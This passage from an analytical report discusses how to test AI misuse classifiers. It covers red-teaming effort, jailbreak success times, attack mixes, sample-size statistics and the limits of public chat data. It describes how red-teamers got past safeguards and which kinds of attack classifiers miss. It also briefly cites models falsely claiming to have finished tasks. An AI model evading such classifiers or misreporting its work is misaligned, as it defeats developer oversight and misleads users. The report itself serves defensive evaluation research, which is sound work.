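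The paper also found some of the largest differences between two red-teaming events held a year apart at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Conversations from the two events differed more in length than jailbreaks did from ordinary chats. Where and when the data came from therefore mattered more for length than whether the conversation was an attack, which is the same problem that Fomin found in mixed benchmarks.

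### What public chats can predict

OpenAI has tested whether WildChat can substitute for its private traffic, but the test concerns misbehaviour by models, not misuse by people. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations through five recent OpenAI models and used an automated grader to look for 19 kinds of bad output, such as hateful text or false claims of having finished a task. They compared the rates of these outputs with those in production traffic, based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

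The predictions were rough but informative, even though the conversations were two to three years old. About 95% of them fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate, and the rates spanned four orders of magnitude. In the companion paper, Williams and colleagues report that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production traffic. Predictions from WildChat also identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

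WildChat did much worse on problems that arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. For the six categories most connected to such work, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is therefore weakest for the kind of coding tool used by most of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse.

The results suggest that public chats can help outsiders study how a model behaves in everyday conversation. Outsiders could plausibly also use these chats to measure a classifier's false alarm rate, although people who came to test the model's limits would raise it.

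### Why developers keep abuse data private

Sheahan and Carroll note that AI companies usually cannot share real conversations because the conversations are private. Abuse records may also contain information about victims. In one operation that Anthropic disrupted, Russian hackers stole a database with more than 300,000 national identity records. Tamkin and colleagues report that even inside Anthropic, only a small number of authorised staff can see the results of Clio's safety analyses.

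Competition is another reason that AI vendors often withhold their logs, according to Zheng and colleagues. Publishing the cases that a classifier caught and missed would also help attackers avoid it. Pinterest keeps even its prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential.

Developers share some of what they find. Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and industry partners when it considers this appropriate, and its September report lists technical indicators such as the attackers' internet addresses. Guru and colleagues contributed results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches and published an interactive, anonymised map of the techniques they observed. Another company could use an attacker's internet address to look for the same group on its own service, but it would need the messages themselves to measure a classifier's recall.

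Regulators can require companies to report error rates without requiring them to release the underlying conversations. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must report the precision and recall of their automated content removal and explain how they calculated them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify what data to use for these calculations. A platform could count every removal that nobody successfully appealed as correct, and its reported accuracy would then improve if it granted fewer appeals. A rule for misuse classifiers would have the same loophole if it let developers measure recall on the cases their own classifiers had found.

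Kaur considers a collection of real attack traffic a higher priority than larger benchmarks, and separately proposes that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. Such a body could run a developer's classifier on confidential conversations and return only the scores. This would protect the data, but the test set would have the same selection bias as the records it was drawn from.

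Cases from another company would reduce that bias, because different classifiers and investigators found them. Some malicious groups use several companies' models. If one developer reported 40 operations to a second developer whose service they had also used, and the second had already caught 24 of them, its estimated recall on such operations would be 60%. That estimate could still be too high, because groups that use several services may be larger and easier to notice, and both companies could miss the most careful ones.

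## When are written attacks the right test, and what do they say about real users?

Written attacks are the right test when a developer needs to know whether a capable attacker could get past a classifier, especially for harms with few or no real examples. They can also help estimate how many real attackers the classifier catches, but only if the developer knows roughly what mix of attacks real attackers send.

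### The case for written attacks

There are few confirmed real examples of the gravest misuse to test on. Anthropic did not assert that the scientists meant any harm even in the biology cases it published in September 2026. A developer that waited for confirmed attempts to build a biological weapon before testing its classifier would test it too late.

Past users are also an unreliable guide to future ones. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) calls this the problem of projection. People who had no use for earlier AI systems may adopt newer ones, and a newer system may help with attacks that an older one could not. Red-teamers can attack a model before its release, when it has no users to observe.

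Someone who writes an attack also knows its purpose, whereas investigators reviewing real traffic often cannot tell an honest security researcher from a criminal. The labels on written attacks still contain errors. Kramár and colleagues suspect that mislabelled prompts account for some of the misses in their cyber tests, and most of the bounty prompts that Anthropic replayed without safeguards produced answers of little use to an attacker.

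Written attacks also let testers change one thing at a time, as SORRY-Bench does with wording. Real attackers do not supply sets of requests that differ in only one way.

### Worst case and average case

Average recall is the share of real attacks that a classifier catches, with each kind of attack weighted by how often attackers use it. A worst-case test measures how much effort a capable attacker needs to find an attack the classifier misses.

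A classifier can have nearly perfect recall on real traffic and still have a serious weakness. If it misses only one obscure trick, its recall can stay high until someone posts the trick on a forum and many attackers adopt it. The earlier recall figure was correct, but the developer could have learned of the weakness in advance only by deliberately searching for it.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use such a search to estimate risk. The hypothetical attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the protected model to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each red-teamer gets fulfilled for a given number of hours spent evading the safeguards, then compares those hours with the time novices would be willing to spend.

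Red-teaming gives a cautious estimate of what attackers can do only if the red-teamers are at least as able, well equipped and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success, drop the weakest performers and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. Red-teamers may also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker would need answers in a particular order.

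*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving red-teamers extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they do. It also recommends keeping red-teamers separate from the people who build the defences, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

Cunningham and colleagues report that, against the older classifiers, Anthropic's red-teaming produced four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. These took an average of 27 hours each, by the red-teamers' own count. The red-teamers found only one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the production system. These times are more useful than a recall figure for judging protection against a determined attacker, though a single 100-hour success is thin evidence.

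A common objection is that red-teamers may be neither the strongest attackers nor typical ones. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme beat a version that its participants had not fully beaten, which supports the first part of the objection. Red-teamers also cannot try some methods that criminals use, such as stolen API keys. Clymer and colleagues propose asking experts to estimate how much illegal methods would help someone get around account bans, but this relies on judgement rather than a test.

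Red-team queries do not have to be typical of real traffic in a worst-case test, as long as the red-teamers are stronger than the attackers they stand in for. In an estimate of average recall, that extra strength introduces error. Real attackers also do things that do not depend on skill at disguising requests. The studio behind the dating scam in Anthropic's report needed no jailbreak, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companionship app. A red team could spend months on disguises without finding out whether the classifier recognises fraud that looks like ordinary use.

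Even a worst-case test depends on knowing something about real attackers. Clymer and colleagues leave the wording to the red-teamers, but they want the requests to cover each stage of an attack in the proportions a malicious actor would use. They acknowledge that this is difficult when there are many ways to cause a harm. One answer is to choose tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work, on the reasoning that someone who cannot get help with those probably cannot get help with the rest. Their method also assumes that an attack takes days or weeks, which gives the developer time to respond, so it would not suit attacks as fast as the extortion group's data thefts.

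### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry divide evidence about malicious use into three stages. *Plausibility* is whether someone could use an AI system for a particular harm at all, and red-teamers can establish it with a single success. *Performance* is how well the system does the job, including its reliability and cost, and researchers measure it with benchmarks and experiments. *Observed use* is whether people actually use the system that way, and the evidence comes from company monitoring, journalism and incident databases.

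The framework is about AI systems, but it also works for misuse classifiers with slightly different questions.

| Stage | Question about the classifier | Main evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can anyone get this kind of misuse past it? | Red-teaming and bug bounties | How many real attackers would succeed |
| Performance | How often does it catch a defined set of attacks, and how much effort does evasion take? | Benchmarks, synthetic queries and timed red-teaming | Whether real attacks resemble the set |
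| Observed use | Who misuses the service, for what, and how often? | Abuse investigations and threat-intelligence reports | What undetected and future attackers do |

A developer can do well at the first two stages and still test for the wrong kind of misuse. In one of Goldstein and Sastry's examples, researchers worry that terrorists will use a language model to invent a chemical weapon, but the terrorists use it to plan the timing, location and communications of an attack. A classifier trained to detect dangerous chemistry could have perfect recall in the researchers' test and still flag none of the terrorists' queries.

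One cause of such errors is mirroring, in which analysts assume that adversaries will misuse a system the way the analysts would. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if encryption code became public. Instead, criminals used encryption to avoid detection. More performance testing would not have corrected the analysts' assumption, because they would have tested for the threat they already had in mind.

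Observed use can correct red-teaming because it shows what people actually use a model for, what kind of actor they are, and how often the use occurs. However, developers' records of this use have selection bias. Goldstein and Sastry suggest using observed cases to choose what red-teamers try next, which would combine real attackers' aims with a deliberate search for weaknesses.

### What a clean result proves

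Suppose a classifier catches every attack in a test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the *n* attacks are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a classifier catches all 520 attacks in AdvBench, its miss rate is at most 0.57%, or about one in 174 attacks, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test.

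Kaur calculated the sample sizes needed for rarer failures. Those failures were harmful answers from models, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier's misses.

| Miss rate to rule out | Independent attacks needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

A sample of the size in the first row is easy to collect, and many published miss rates are well above 1%. For most classifiers, sample size therefore matters less than whether the attacks resemble real ones.

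Sample size matters more when even a rare miss could be catastrophic. A miss rate of 0.57% would let through 570 of 100,000 attacks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict rare failures from a small test. They estimate the probability *p* that each query produces a harmful output, even if it usually produces a refusal, and convert it to a score:

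*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The highest score in a set of queries tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

The method was tested on Claude models' answers to machine-generated questions about dangerous substances, not on a classifier. A developer could perhaps adapt it for a classifier by examining how close the detected attacks came to scoring below the threshold. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not change tactics, so it extends a test to a larger scale without making it more realistic.

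All these calculations require independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, revising each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system therefore amount to far fewer independent trials.

A red team's failure is also weak evidence if the same team would have failed against a poor classifier. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a system known to have the weakness. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against a seriously flawed classifier, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After *n* independent campaigns without a success, the odds that the classifier is seriously flawed are multiplied by

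[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If *q*₀ is 0.85, because the red team beats almost any classifier, even five failed campaigns cut them only to about an eighth. Red-teamers using a similar procedure found 13 serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's older classifiers, which provides a rough positive control.

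### How near-duplicates shrink the sample

Many test sets contain families of similar attacks, such as one request in several disguises. A classifier that catches one member of a family is more likely to catch the others, so each extra member adds less information. If families have *m* members and the correlation between outcomes within a family is *ρ*, the effective sample size is roughly

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

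A correlation of 0 means the outcomes within a family are unrelated, and 1 means the classifier catches all of a family or none of it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the denominator is 3.4, so a set of 520 attacks gives about as much information as 153 independent ones. Putting 153 into the earlier formula raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 0.57% to about 1.9%.

Kaur warns that this substitution is only an approximation. A more suitable model, the beta-binomial, gives each family its own miss rate. With the same family size and correlation, its upper limit is about 1.2%. Both methods give an upper limit at least twice as high as a calculation that ignores the correlation.

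Adding more versions of the same requests soon stops helping. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of families divided by *ρ*, however large the families are. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were tested on 5,681 held-out attempts based on ten questions. If the correlation within each question were 0.1, those attempts would be equivalent to about 98 independent attacks, and 50,000 attempts on the same questions would still be equivalent to fewer than 100. The team would have to write new questions to learn much more about the classifier's overall recall.

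### Reweighting the results

A developer that knows the miss rate for each type of attack can estimate the overall miss rate for any mix of those types:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of attack type × miss rate for that type)

The table applies this to the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini, using two invented mixes.

| Attack type | Miss rate | Share in mix A | Contribution | Share in mix B | Contribution |
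|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 80% | 6.9% | 20% | 1.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 26.25% | 10% | 2.6% | 60% | 15.8% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.46% | 10% | 4.2% | 20% | 8.5% |
| **Overall** | | | **13.7%** | | **26.0%** |

The same probe misses nearly twice as many attacks in mix B. The mix can also determine which classifier looks better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to detect attacks, would miss 10.3% of mix A and 14.0% of mix B, fewer than the probe misses in either mix. But the probe is much better than Gemini at detecting known jailbreaks. If those made up 90% of attacks and multi-turn attacks made up the rest, the probe would miss 4.8% and Gemini 9.2%.

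After reviewing 210 benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar adjustment in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They multiply a model's failure rate in each harm category by how often that category appears in real conversations. Without this step, a benchmark treats all categories as equally common, although their real frequencies differ by orders of magnitude.

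The frequencies come from WildChat, which is a reasonable source for estimating how often ordinary users are exposed to harmful answers but a poor one for estimating the mix of malicious traffic.

A weighted average also counts every miss equally, so many detected spam requests can outweigh a missed request for help with a pathogen. A developer should therefore report the most severe harms separately, even if it has a good estimate of the mix of requests. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity.

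### When reweighting fails

Survey researchers call this technique poststratification. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses it to estimate how much of the web is machine-written, and states two assumptions behind it. The researcher must know how large each group is in the target population, and the sampled members of each group must represent the rest.

Evaluations of misuse classifiers often fail the first condition because nobody knows how common each type of attack is in real traffic. A developer who knew nothing about the mix of the three attack types in the table could say only that the probe's overall miss rate is between 8.6% and 42.5%. Even rough knowledge would narrow that range. If the developer knew that at least half of real attacks were short, the upper end would fall to 25.5%.

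The test may also leave out a type of attack altogether. Suppose mix A describes 85% of real attacks and the other 15% are of a type that no tester thought of. The overall miss rate could then range from 11.7%, if the probe catches all of the missing type, to 26.7%, if it catches none.

Reweighting also fails if real attacks of one type differ from the test attacks of that type. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from online services, where reweighting by users' attributes can correct for a change in who the users are but not for a change in how otherwise similar users behave.

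The multi-turn attacks in the Gemini study could have this problem, because a language model wrote them and they all become openly malicious. Suppose the probe misses 10% of conversations with easily recognised intent and 70% of conversations with hard-to-recognise intent. If 27% of the test conversations were of the harder kind, the probe would miss about 26% overall, close to the published figure. If half of real multi-turn attacks were of the harder kind, the probe would miss 40% of them, and its overall miss rate for mix B would be about 34% instead of 26%.

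The developer could split the type in two and reweight again, but only if it knew about the difference and had enough examples of both kinds. Finer categories also make each category's share harder to estimate.

### Bringing tests closer to real misuse

A developer can turn a malicious operation it has uncovered into a test case by replacing names and victims' data while keeping the order of the requests, the languages used, any standing instructions and the ordinary work in between. Outside testers could then use the case without seeing private records.

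Le Jeune and colleagues did something similar with public reports of chatbot failures. They replayed each conversation turn by turn, as if live, to the moderation systems that could process conversations. They made harmless counterparts by rewriting only the chatbot's replies. A misuse test would need counterparts in which the user's purpose is different, such as an honest companionship app to compare with the dating scam.

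Rewriting a case can make it easier or harder to detect. A developer can check by running the same classifier on the original and rewritten versions and comparing recall. This comparison cannot remove the bias in which incidents become known. In almost 90% of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, the main harm was to the reputation of the company running the chatbot, probably in part because the review relied on public reports. Fraud that attracted little attention would rarely appear in such reports.

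A new classifier can score live traffic without blocking anything, as Anthropic's did for a month. Reviewers can then read the flagged conversations to estimate its precision.

A silent run can also show how two classifiers' recall compares, even when neither value is known. Suppose both score the same traffic, and reviewers confirm 60 malicious conversations among the old classifier's flags and 75 among the new one's. The new classifier's recall is 1.25 times as high, because both counts are divided by the same unknown total of malicious conversations. Reviewers need to read only the flagged conversations.

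The comparison does not show what both classifiers missed or how attackers will react once the new classifier starts blocking them. Finding the shared misses requires a random audit.

Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue after release, and red-teamers to search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks as real attackers would. They also withhold the harmful requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so that the team cannot tune the classifier to the test.

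Frequent changes to the classifier and the test make it hard to tell which one has improved, a problem that also affects comparisons between OpenAI's system cards. The developer can solve this by running the old and new classifiers on both the old and new tests after each change.

Separate figures for red-team queries, synthetic queries and real cases would let readers see whether the classifier does worse on real cases. Each figure needs the number of cases, the number of misses, the unit of analysis and some measure of how similar the cases are.

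Developers have often left such details out of reports on their models. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures and found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. None gave enough information to correct for similar prompts. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported a problem with 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

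If results are reported separately for each type of misuse, a company that builds a coding assistant could give more weight to cyberattacks, and one that runs a companionship app could give more weight to romance fraud.
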